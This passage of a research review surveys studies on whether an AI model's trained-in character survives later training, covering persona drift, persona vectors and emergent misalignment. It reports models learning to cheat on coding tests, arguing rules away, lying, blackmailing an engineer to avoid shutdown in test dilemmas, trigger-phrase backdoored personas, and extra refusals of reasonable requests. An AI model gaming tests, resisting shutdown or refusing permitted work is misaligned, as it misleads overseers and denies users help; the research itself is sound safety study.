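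This differs from an earlier finding in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on documents discussing their intended character before teaching them how to behave. Khursheed and colleagues, who adapted their document-writing method from that paper, report that its experiments found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret them. But those experiments included no later training that rewarded the model for finding an exception.

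Khursheed and colleagues also tried putting the constitution back in the prompt and, separately, beginning the model's reasoning with a reminder of it, but neither brought harmful answers close to their earlier level. A short instruction therefore doesn't seem enough to restore the character. Simple forgetting is a poor explanation, since the models still discussed their rules. They seem to have kept the rules but learned to interpret them more narrowly.

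Coding gave a similar result. The researchers trained models in programming environments with exploitable grading, then gave them tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to constitution questions didn't reduce the cheating, even though some of the questions were about not gaming a metric. The questions were single conversational exchanges, whereas the cheating happened over many steps of programming. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that constitution training in similar programming tasks might work better.

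### Changes outside the rewarded behaviour

The character survived better on tasks the opposing reward didn't cover. Even after learning to cheat at code, the character-trained models gamed the short written tasks about half as often as the original model. Training on harmful requests made the original model lie more on MASK but barely changed how often the character-trained models lied. Character training had hardly improved honesty at first, but it seems to have made honesty harder for later training to reduce.

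The taught preferences are a cleaner test because the original model had hardly any of them. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived further reinforcement learning. The preference for America often eroded, whether or not the later training rewarded breaking a rule, and even when the constitution judge was still rewarding the model for following its rules. Ordinary training prompts rarely involve cheese, but they may well involve countries and companies, where the model could return to a chat model's older habit of even-handedness. This is a guess, but it would explain why two preferences that were taught together fared so differently.

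Lying also rose in the assigned-rules model after it learned to cheat at code. Reinforcement learning on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, which nobody had deliberately made exploitable, raised lying too. Without that comparison, the researchers could have mistaken a general effect of training on code for a conflict between the character and the reward.

These results all come from one 20-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, and each constitution went through character training only once. The disguise also appeared in half of each batch, which made the opposing training far more concentrated than an accidental flaw in a chemistry course would be. Khursheed and colleagues describe a simpler experiment by Colognese and Ward (2026), who used SFT alone to give models a character that was for, against or neutral about cheating, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating. The anti-cheating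 models that learned to cheat showed more motivated reasoning. A model can therefore learn to argue rules away without a long constitution or three stages of training.

### When later training helps the character or ignores it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, is the best-known report of a trained-in character surviving later training. It covers four versions of a small Claude model. One had only SFT on ordinary chat and tool-use data. The other three first trained on documents about Claude's constitution. Of these, one then trained on the same ordinary data, another on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, and the third on answers about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness.

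The main tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could do something seriously wrong, such as blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of constitution documents and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that the versions that behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in behaving admirably.

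This comparison does follow the model over the course of training, but the later training rewarded conduct much like the character's. It usefully tests whether the documents still make a difference after reinforcement learning. The equivalent for the tutor would be to follow character training with more tutoring practice and find that it still tutored well. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model learning to game its tasks in environments that encourage it, so Khursheed and colleagues' results don't contradict theirs.

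Khursheed and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which the later training seems closer to neutral. The study trained models against scheming, which includes secretly breaking rules and deliberately underperforming. Further reinforcement learning on capabilities only slightly weakened the effect of that training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is the main evidence that neutral training can remove an advantage gained in earlier training. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model. They midtrained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well when they have the chance to misbehave, and another on the same number of documents about AIs that misbehave. The third skipped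 midtraining. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on maths, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three models still ranked in the expected order. In ordinary chat, the copies trained on good and bad AIs scored alike on all but two tests. The good-AI copy did better in a blackmail scenario, and the bad-AI copy did better on the other test. The three models' average scores on the tests with tools and code did not differ significantly.

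It may be misleading to call this a loss. On every chat test except blackmail, the models' behaviour improved during reinforcement learning. When a plain model improves faster than one with a trained character, C2 rises towards F2 and controlled retention falls, even though the character model has not got worse. The documents also described AIs in general, not the assistant the model would become, so the result is better evidence about whether stories create a lasting tendency than about whether a specified character survives.

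### A few contrary examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, gave their models a more definite motive. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. Under a Charter, the dispatcher gives each run to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, regardless of cost, and follows further rules to break ties. Under the rival motive, Coin, it maximises profit.

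Researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter. After general training in following instructions, the model saw 8,192 examples of the dispatcher's job in which the Charter and Coin, the profit-seeking alternative, led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when the researchers repeated the job training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to show the dispatcher choosing profit over the Charter. For a model trained on Coin documents, the same share of contrary examples cut profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%.

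Only 2% of the examples favoured the profit motive, but the other 8,028 gave the model no reason to prefer either motive. Suppose the model's choices reflect its odds between the two. The odds in favour of the Charter fell from 9:1 to about 0.15:1, a 60-fold change. Spread evenly over 164 examples, that change requires a profit-seeking dispatcher to be only about 2.5% more likely than a Charter-following one to produce each example. Real training doesn't update odds this neatly, but the calculation shows how a small amount of consistent evidence can outweigh a large body of documents if everything else is ambiguous.

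This gives the tutor's owner a reason to look for chemistry examples that conflict with the character, even if there are few of them. For example, a course might contain 164 pieces of completed homework among thousands of neutral explanations.

The contrary examples were part of the training that first taught the model to do the dispatcher's job, so the model had not already practised following the Charter in that job. A tutor that had already learned to teach in character might keep that character for longer. Khursheed and colleagues' models had more practice at following their rules and still stopped following one within 120 steps, but the opposing training was much heavier.

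Fine-tuning can weaken a trained-in behaviour even when none of the examples contradict it. In a second setting, Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about an invented programming language, Python 4, whose oddities include a third truth value called Perhaps. They then fine-tuned the models on code that used four of the language's rules and left out another four. As expected, the models used the first four more often, but they also used the omitted four less often. If the chemistry examples show the tutor's patience but never its rule about homework, the tutor might likewise follow that rule less often.

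In a separate experiment with a Gemma model, reinforcement learning preserved less of the trained-in character than SFT did. After SFT on ambiguous examples, the Charter-trained version was 34 points more likely than a control to follow the Charter. After reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task, with no visible reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, and both versions came to prefer profit. This is some evidence against the expectation that a model keeps more of its old behaviour when it trains on its own answers, but Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

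### Protection against harmful fine-tuning

A trained-in character may limit how far damage from later training spreads, even if it can't prevent the damage. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and generated conversations to test these traits in twelve domains. These conversations made up 5% of a reinforcement learning run, and the rest was standard tasks.

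The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests than a model that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on standard tasks alone, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant gain on any of the ten tests they checked, so the gains came from the reward rather than the subject matter.

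They then fine-tuned both the trait-trained model and a copy from before the reinforcement learning to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell, so smaller numbers are better.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | With trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
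| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Trait training protected only slightly on the two medical tests, where the fine-tuning directly trained bad answers. It protected much more against emergent misalignment, which shows up in the other three tests. Similarly, Khursheed and colleagues' models learned whatever the training rewarded but kept some of their character elsewhere.

Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in the comparison. The other model had none of the reinforcement learning, so a long training run on standard tasks alone might have given the same protection. Khursheed and colleagues describe this baseline as matched for compute, but that is true only of the paper's main comparisons.

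One test did compare the trait-trained model with a matched model, using harmful prompts. A prompt asking for bad medical guidance lowered the matched model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful guidance raised both scores by about 0.09, so trait training hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions. This supports the idea that the traits themselves are harder to dislodge, but prompts are easier to resist than changes to the weights.

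The protection came with slightly more refusals. In everyday conversations, the trait-trained model refused 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the matched model. A tutor trained this way might turn down a few more reasonable requests.

Khursheed and colleagues also cite earlier work by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) on models trained to stop refusing requests. Simple training of this kind produced broader misalignment and an incoherent character, and adding character training reduced both. The model without the rule against harm also learned to give harmful answers more slowly, so a character may not have to address a harm directly to limit its spread. It is still unclear what this protection depends on. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations for the trait training, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Good traits can evidently spread without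 wide coverage, but wide coverage may still matter for making them last.

### Putting the character in earlier

A deeper character might be harder to remove, and installing it earlier could make it deeper. Minder and colleagues tried this with Synthetic Persona Pretraining, which inserts first-person reflections on a constitution into pretraining text. They trained their larger models on 500 billion tokens. About 10% of the documents had a reflection, averaging 53 tokens, so reflections made up only around 0.55% of the training text.

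In a controlled comparison, one model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only at the end. Both then had SFT on the same 300,000 conversations. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, the early model chose the safe option more often than the late model, by about 4 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points at 3 billion, although the larger models also had five times as much pretraining text. The early models also ranked truthfulness and justice as their highest values, while the others put learning and creativity first.

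These gains depended on what Minder and colleagues call persona binding. Pretraining had taught the model a persona with the intended values, but the model had to learn in later training that the assistant was that persona. The benefits shrank when the researchers trained on the same conversation prompts with their original answers instead of answers written to express the persona. This happened even though a special marker that came before every reflection was also present when the assistant spoke, which could have connected the two.

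So dialogue training that doesn't oppose a persona can still fail to pass it on to the assistant. The low score alone doesn't show whether the persona is gone or the assistant isn't using it. Someone could check by giving the model an ordinary document followed by the marker. If the model still wrote a thoughtful reflection, the persona would still be in the weights.

Kutasov and colleagues saw signs of incomplete attachment in Claude too. After constitution training, a model answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. In one of their dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Incomplete attachment might also explain part of OpenAI's negative result, since its later training covered maths, code and reasoning but never presented the assistant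 as one of the well-behaved AIs in the documents.

Minder and colleagues have not shown that a character trained in early survives specialised fine-tuning, because their main results come from models tested straight after conversation training. The obvious next experiment is to give the same neutral fine-tuning to models that learned the character early and models that learned it late, and see which change less.

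### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree most sharply because the later training pushed in different directions. Characters kept their lead when reinforcement learning rewarded similar conduct, but models learned to break rules when it rewarded rule-breaking. Results were mixed for training that neither rewarded nor opposed the character. Anti-scheming behaviour and cheese preferences mostly lasted, while the preference for America and the Python rules that models had not practised faded.

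The depth of the character probably matters in these neutral cases. OpenAI used documents alone, while Khursheed and colleagues added demonstrations and rewards. Baines and colleagues tested how much documents can do without demonstrations in the final training, which covered five of the Charter's rules and left out two others. Document training raised how often GLM followed those two from 19% to 53%, but for a Gemma model the rise was only from 26% to 37%. The benefit shrank when the researchers also replaced the documents' worked examples of these two rules with descriptions.

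Training examples seem to work better when they include reasons as well as correct behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to their tests, in which the assistant always declined to misbehave, but this only cut the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. However, these figures measure how well a character generalises to new situations before any later training. Khursheed and colleagues' value-grounded models had also learned reasons, but this didn't help them when the reward conflicted with their rules.

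The same model can appear to have kept or lost its trained-in character depending on the measure used. One of Baines and colleagues' two Charter-trained dispatchers followed the Charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. Yet in conversation they knew its rules about equally well and were about equally likely to say that they preferred rules to profit. A retention study that relied on asking them would have found no difference.

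Questions about a character can still be useful. Kutasov and colleagues found that, before reinforcement learning, models with better recall of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. Reinforcement learning then improved recall but not the answers to open-ended questions, and the researchers don't fully understand why. Knowing the rules can therefore go together with following them when a character is new but not after later training, so a questionnaire that predicted the tutor's behaviour before the chemistry course may not predict it afterwards.

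Baines and colleagues also ran a more revealing test, varying how much more the Charter's choice of crew cost than the cheapest one. As the price rose, the model without contrary examples kept following the Charter, while the model with 2% contrary examples increasingly gave way. The tutor's owner could run a similar test before and after the course, using scripted students who ask for finished homework. Some would ask politely once, and others would ask repeatedly with a deadline an hour away. The owner could then compare how much pressure it takes before the tutor gives in.

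## How ordinary task training shifts the default assistant persona

If a student asks an AI chemistry tutor whether it's all right to lie to a friend, the tutor's instructions don't cover the question, so the answer comes from the default assistant persona. Without a written description of that persona to score against, researchers choose some traits, measure them before and after training, and report how much each changed. This method misses changes in any trait they didn't choose.

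### Six training objectives on harmless data

*Objective Matters* makes this before-and-after comparison for six training objectives (the quantities that training tries to minimise). The main persona results are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on GSM8K, as in Oh and colleagues' experiment. Every run used LoRA with the same settings and stopped after a fixed number of tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000. At roughly 200 tokens per worked example, that is 125 to 4,000 examples, so a chemistry course of several thousand answers would be near or above the top of that range.

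Two of the six are plain SFT and DPO. The other four are:

- Conditional fine-tuning puts a learned marker for "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt, and uses the marker again when the model is in service.
- Inoculation prompting is SFT with an instruction added to half of the prompts, asking for some unwanted behaviour such as a logical fallacy.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a small preference term to the SFT loss, so the model learns the good answer and learns to favour it over a bad one.
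- KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities.

The persona score covers three traits that psychologists call the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy. The questions come from a 2022 set that Anthropic produced largely with language models. For each question, the researchers took the probability that the model gives the answer a person with the trait would give, then averaged these probabilities. This is the finer-grained kind of questionnaire score, but it still relies on the model's self-report.

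At small token budgets, the scores hardly moved, and most changes were within the margin of error. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, agreement with the Dark Triad answers clearly rose under SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, most of all under SFT. Under ORPO and the KL penalty, agreement was statistically indistinguishable from the original model's at every budget. The paper is less clear about conditional fine-tuning, which it says reduces the drift but doesn't remove it. It describes inoculation prompting the same way in one place, but elsewhere says that inoculation prompting closely tracks SFT.

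Training on correct solutions to arithmetic problems can therefore make a chat model agree more with statements a manipulative person would agree with. *Objective Matters* found broadly similar patterns with a Qwen and a Gemma model and with engineering, legal and cybersecurity data, though legal data caused less drift. The paper plots the size of the drift but doesn't give the numbers, so it is easier to say which objectives caused drift than whether a user would notice it.

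### Less drift, but also less maths

Models trained with objectives that preserved the persona also learned less. At 800,000 tokens, the model trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5% of GSM8K problems and the ORPO model solved 60.0%. ORPO was also behind at small token budgets. SFT was close to inoculation prompting, and the KL penalty produced smaller gains than either.

A gap of 13.5 points makes the persona comparison hard to interpret. Wen and Zhang avoided this problem by training every model to the same level on the new task. *Objective Matters* measured every objective at several budgets, so it could make a similar comparison, but it compares drift at equal token counts.

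It's unclear whether any of the models learned much maths. Oh and colleagues scored the same Llama model at 83.5% on GSM8K before training and 75.8% after SFT. Their prompts included personas and their set-up differed in other ways, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 73.5% looks more like their score after SFT than an improvement. Some of the apparent capability may be the habit of writing short solutions in GSM8K's format.

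The comparison also doesn't hold the data fully constant. DPO and ORPO need a rejected answer for each prompt, and the researchers included unsafe responses among these, so the DPO and ORPO models got some safety training that the SFT models did not. This could be part of the reason ORPO models drifted less than SFT models, but not all of it, because the DPO models had the same kind of safety training and still drifted.

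*Objective Matters* suggests that ORPO's supervised part anchors the model while its preference part keeps good and bad answers apart. But SFT, which uses only the supervised part, drifted most, and ORPO's preference part had a weight of only 0.05. The two parts may have an effect together that neither has alone, or ORPO may have learned more slowly.

The result for inoculation prompting is easier to understand. The method was designed for training data that contains bad behaviour. If the prompt asks for that behaviour, the model can learn it as a response to the request rather than as a general habit. GSM8K's solutions contain no bad behaviour. Pairing a prompt that asks for a logical fallacy with a correct solution may train the model to ignore such requests, which would help against some attacks, but there is no obvious reason it would preserve the default persona.

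### The formulas

The cleanest comparison is between SFT and the KL penalty, because both used the same answers. The loss to be minimised should be

loss = task loss + λ · KL(trained model ‖ original model)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Objective Matters* prints a minus sign instead. Minimising that version would reward the model for moving away from the original, the reverse of what the accompanying text describes. The slip probably comes from reinforcement learning, where developers maximise the reward minus the penalty, as Lambert sets it out. Subtracting is correct there because the whole expression is being made larger.

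The penalty coefficient was only 0.001 per unit of divergence in the loss. It is a little surprising that such a small penalty could keep a persona from shifting. Measuring how far each model moved from the original would help explain this.

The printed DPO formula has a gap as well. It compares the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers but leaves out the frozen reference model. In the standard version, which Lambert gives, the model is scored on how much it has widened the gap between the two answers since training began:

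log [p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)] − log [p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)]

If the training code followed the printed formula, the DPO models were trained without the part of DPO that keeps a model near its starting point, and their drift would be weak evidence about DPO as developers normally use it. If the code was standard and only the formula is wrong, the error doesn't affect the result.

### What a rise in the score could mean

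*Objective Matters* also tested emotional understanding, toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias. Most scores stayed roughly level during training, and the paper concludes that the drift is towards a specific persona and is not a general decline in conduct.

The Dark Triad result could also come from the model becoming less certain of all its answers about itself. Suppose a chat model gives the Machiavellian answer a probability of 0.10, and training on arithmetic moves its probabilities on every question about itself halfway towards even odds. The probability of the Machiavellian answer would rise to 0.30, but the model would have become vaguer about its character without becoming more manipulative. The researchers could check this by adding questions about pleasant traits. If the probability of the kind answer fell from 0.90 to 0.70 over the same training, the Dark Triad result would mostly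 reflect a loss of confidence.

The Dark Triad is a small part of an assistant's character. A score on these items wouldn't show whether the chemistry course had made the model terse, more willing to guess, or less inclined to ask what a student meant. A steady score isn't a sign that the model is safe, either. Averaged over all budgets, jailbreak attempts succeeded 11.5% of the time against the models trained on maths with the KL penalty, the highest rate of the six methods, although the personas of these models had not measurably changed. The rate was 8.5% for SFT, 6.8% for ORPO and 10.1% for inoculation prompting, which *Objective Matters* recommends for its robustness. The advantage of inoculation prompting over SFT appears at the larger budgets, and on GSM8K it disappears in the average over all budgets.

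### Looking for the shift inside the model

Questionnaires can only ask about traits through the model's answers. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure a trait in the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token. Lambert describes the procedure. For a trait such as patience, it goes as follows:

1. A capable model reads a short description of the trait and writes pairs of instructions, one asking for patience and the other for impatience.
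2. The model under study answers the same questions under both instructions.
3. The researchers record the activations at a chosen layer and average them over the tokens of each answer.
4. They average the patient answers together and the impatient answers together, then subtract the second average from the first.

The result is a direction in the space of activations:

v = average activation (patient) − average activation (impatient)

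To see whether training has moved a model along this direction, a researcher gives the original and fine-tuned models the same neutral prompts, subtracts the original's average activation from the fine-tuned model's, and projects the difference onto v. The shift is (h_after − h_before) · v / ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this invented example uses two. If v = (3, 4), its length is 5. If the average activation goes from (6, 2) to (4, 1) over the chemistry course, the difference is (−2, −1) and the shift is (−6 − 4) / 5 = −2, which means the model has moved two units in the impatient direction.

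Lambert reports that the projection at the last token of a prompt predicts how strongly the trait will show in the reply. Projections can also help screen training data. If the model's activations on a chemistry answer lie much further towards impatience than they would on the model's own answer, the owner can review that chemistry answer before training on it.

The shift may also be detectable from the training prompts alone. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found moderate to high overlap between the changes on training prompts and those on unrelated evaluation prompts. Activations recorded before fine-tuning also predicted much of how the fine-tuned model would score on particular questions. So the model's starting point, as well as the training data, affects where its persona is likely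 to change. However, this fine-tuning was meant to produce misalignment, and training on chemistry might change the activations less.

### Whether the direction itself stays put

All of this assumes that the patience direction means the same thing before and after training. The steering results in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* give some support for this, since some vectors from very early in training still worked on the finished chat model. For the four traits studied (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), usable vectors began to appear within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. Results on a second model, Apertus-8B, were similar, except that most evil vectors had almost no effect on its chat version.

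The directions kept changing during pretraining. Early vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) with those from the end of pretraining. A vector can therefore still steer a model even when it points far from the model's current direction for the trait. This matters more for projection than for steering, because movement along the current direction would look much smaller when measured along the old one. Most of the change happened early in pretraining, and fine-tuning on a few thousand chemistry answers would presumably cause far less. Still, extracting the vector again after fine-tuning and comparing it with the original is a simple precaution.

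Results from the same study hint at which parts of a default persona ordinary SFT is likely to change. At the SFT stage, steering towards impoliteness became less effective, while steering towards the other three traits became more effective. The researchers attribute the first change to the polite register of the demonstrations, and suspect the second occurred because the chat model is easier to measure. If they are right about politeness, the manner of the chemistry answers will also affect the assistant's manner outside chemistry.

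### Which traits belong to the default

Measuring drift from the default persona requires some idea of which traits it contains. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) used persona vectors to map 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if a judge scored it at least 70 out of 100 without steering and strong steering added no more than 10 points. Traits that started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points with steering were steerable, and most of the rest were intractable.

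Both models were helpful and task-minded by default. All nine traits for working as an agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both. So were most of the eight traits for teaching young children, including caring ones like patience; the exceptions were expressive traits like playfulness. A tutoring company could therefore expect patience from either model without asking for it, but training the model on the chemistry course could remove that patience.

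The two models differed more on general traits. Of the 19 traits, Qwen had 3 natural and 16 steerable, while gpt-oss had 7 natural, 7 steerable and 4 intractable. For the remaining trait, evil, the procedure failed at the second step because gpt-oss refused to write evil answers, so Zeng and colleagues instead used a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the same model. Persona vectors are so hardest to obtain for the traits that a model's training most firmly excludes, which are among those an owner would most want to monitor.

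The map shows each model at only one moment, because the researchers did not fine-tune the models and map them again. They also steered traits only upward. Steering natural traits downward would be more useful, since those traits have little room to rise. The judge was also gpt-oss itself, although its scores followed much the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's on the three traits the researchers checked.

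A broader measure needs no list of traits. According to Lambert, *The Assistant Axis* recorded activations for more than 275 character types, from engineers to tricksters, and subtracted their average from the average for the ordinary assistant. A model's position along the resulting axis shows how assistant-like it is at that moment. The axis was designed to track drift within conversations, but a model's owner could also compare the model's position before and after fine-tuning. The axis would miss any change that leaves the model just as assistant-like, such as a patient assistant becoming brisk.

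### Steering during training

Once researchers have a vector for an unwanted trait, they can subtract it from the model's activations whenever the model generates text. Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If the training data pulls the model towards, say, sycophancy, the added vector already supplies it, so training pushes the weights less in that direction.

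Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tried this on the sort of training a company might do. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 question-and-answer pairs. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also made things up more often on unrelated questions. Their explanation is that the model can't easily distinguish a true fact it has never seen from an invented one. Training on such facts can teach it the facts, or teach it to be an assistant that states things it isn't sure of.

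This result is more worrying for the tutor's owner than the Dark Triad result. The training data was true and harmless, and the score was based on the model's writing rather than its descriptions of itself. The trait that changed would also harm students, because a tutor that has learned a thousand new facts about chemistry might start making up facts about history.

Both kinds of steering brought the hallucination score back to its starting level of about 20 out of 100, at different costs:

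| Training on new facts | Accuracy on new facts | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93% | 1.00 |
| Steering during training | 79% | 0.84 |
| Steering only when answering | 37% | 0.36 |

The last column uses 6% as the baseline. Steering during training left MMLU scores intact, but steering at answer time lowered them substantially. The 14-point loss seems more serious than the "minor side effect" Chen and Arditi call it, because the whole purpose of the training was to teach the facts.

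They also steered during training on ordinary medical data that didn't cause any of the traits. MMLU scores hardly changed, but sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual low levels to about zero. Few owners would complain, but the steering still changed the default persona. Keeping a character exactly as it was would require tuning the steering strength, since too much moves the model past its starting point.

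Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found weaker protection and a bigger side effect. They fine-tuned three models on data designed to instil sycophancy or hallucination, which raised these traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. Even at the strongest setting, steering during training left hallucination at 70% or above in every model and sycophancy at 28–76%. The difference could be because they steered at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all layers, or because their data pushed the trait much harder than new facts do.

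Refusals changed far more than hallucination did. After training on the hallucination data without steering, the three models complied with 61%, 72% and 91% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard set of attacks. With the strongest steering, they complied with 22%, 4% and 6%. Much of this drop probably reversed damage that the hallucination data had done to refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects that varied in direction, and in one Llama model it raised compliance from 8.2% to 11.9%. MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points as the steering got stronger, so a team tracking only that benchmark would have missed the change in refusals. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the small differences may be noise, but the drops in HarmBench compliance are probably too large to be.

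### When narrow training changes the whole character

Emergent misalignment, in which models trained only on something like insecure code become hostile on other tasks, is the extreme form of default persona drift. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that the bad character was available before the fine-tuning. In a model that had not yet been fine-tuned, it identified a small set of directions shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful data. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing the directions during training works for the same reason as preventative steering, which adds one: moving the weights along them then does little to reduce the training loss.

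The character expressed in training answers seems to matter more than whether the answers are correct. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two models on answers to everyday questions about health, careers and cars. Answers written in an evil character produced strong misalignment elsewhere and left MMLU scores almost unchanged, while answers that were merely wrong lowered MMLU scores and produced almost no misalignment. Weckauff and colleagues found many harmful answers after training on bad medical advice, but they counted any harmful answer, while Su and colleagues counted only clear malice or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts.

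Fine-tuning can also change a persona in ways that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger phrase, and 500 good answers to the same prompts without it. The models scored close to their usual level on the unwanted traits when the phrase was absent, but much higher when it was present. Testing the default persona before and after training only on prompts without the phrase would have missed the change.

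Researchers disagree about how stable this misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples could undo it almost immediately, then traced most of this effect to a difference in answer length. Once answer lengths were matched, the models could be pushed into misalignment and back repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points to evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

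That last problem affects the evidence that harmless data can have the same effect. *Position* (2026), which argues that claims about misaligned characters need stronger evidence, describes two models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless preferences, one aesthetic and the other scatological. Among their coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively counted as misaligned, compared with a reported 4.0% for a model trained on deliberately bad code. But only 918 and 1,039 of the 1,200 answers from each model passed the test for coherence. Almost a quarter of the first model's answers were too muddled to score, so the training had damaged its coherence as well as its character.

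## Whether a persona and new content must compete

If the tutor gets worse at tutoring after its chemistry course, it is tempting to see the loss as the price of the chemistry. The argument for that view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model uses the same weights for its persona and for the new content.
2. Training on the content gives those weights no signal about the persona.
3. Behaviour that training doesn't reward decays.
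4. So the more content a model learns, the less of its persona it keeps.

Each premise is true of some training runs, but the conclusion needs all three to hold every time.

### Testing the premises

Ordinary fine-tuning does change weights that the persona relies on, but the direction of the change determines whether it does harm. Let g_c be the gradient of the model's error on chemistry, and g_p the gradient of its error on examples of the tutor in character. A training step on chemistry moves the weights by −η · g_c, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the persona error then changes by

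−η (g_c · g_p)

Shared weights make a conflict between the persona and new content possible but not certain. An invented model with two weights, where g_c = (3, 4) and η = 0.01, shows why. If g_p = (4, −3), the product is 12 − 12 = 0 and the persona error does not change. If g_p = (−2, −1), the product is −10 and the error rises by 0.1. If g_p = (2, 1), the product is 10 and the error falls by 0.1, so learning chemistry makes the model a better tutor.

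Fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random, so it can harm a persona more than a random change would. A random change should do little harm because two random directions among billions of weights are almost exactly at right angles. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked seven traits in models during fine-tuning. Most of the variation lay along one direction, mainly towards being less harmless and less helpful. LoRA and full fine-tuning moved the models in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 on every dangerous data set held out for testing. So keeping the original weights fixed, as LoRA does, doesn't necessarily protect a persona. The study was about misalignment, and training on a chemistry course may not move a model the same way.

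A related idea is that the persona suffers because the new material has too little room. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), the research organisation FAR.AI varied the rank of LoRA adapters, which limits how many independent directions of change they can learn. Across ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at around 50. FAR.AI takes this as a sign that parameter limits drive the change in personality. But if a shortage of room were the whole explanation, the smallest adapters should have caused the most misalignment, and their rates were low.

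Training content usually gives some signal about the persona, because every written answer has a manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They also made a cold version that was direct and emotionally neutral. The two sets cover the same content but train different personas. A chemistry course also teaches some manner. The signal is weakest when a checker grades only the final answer, as in RLVR.

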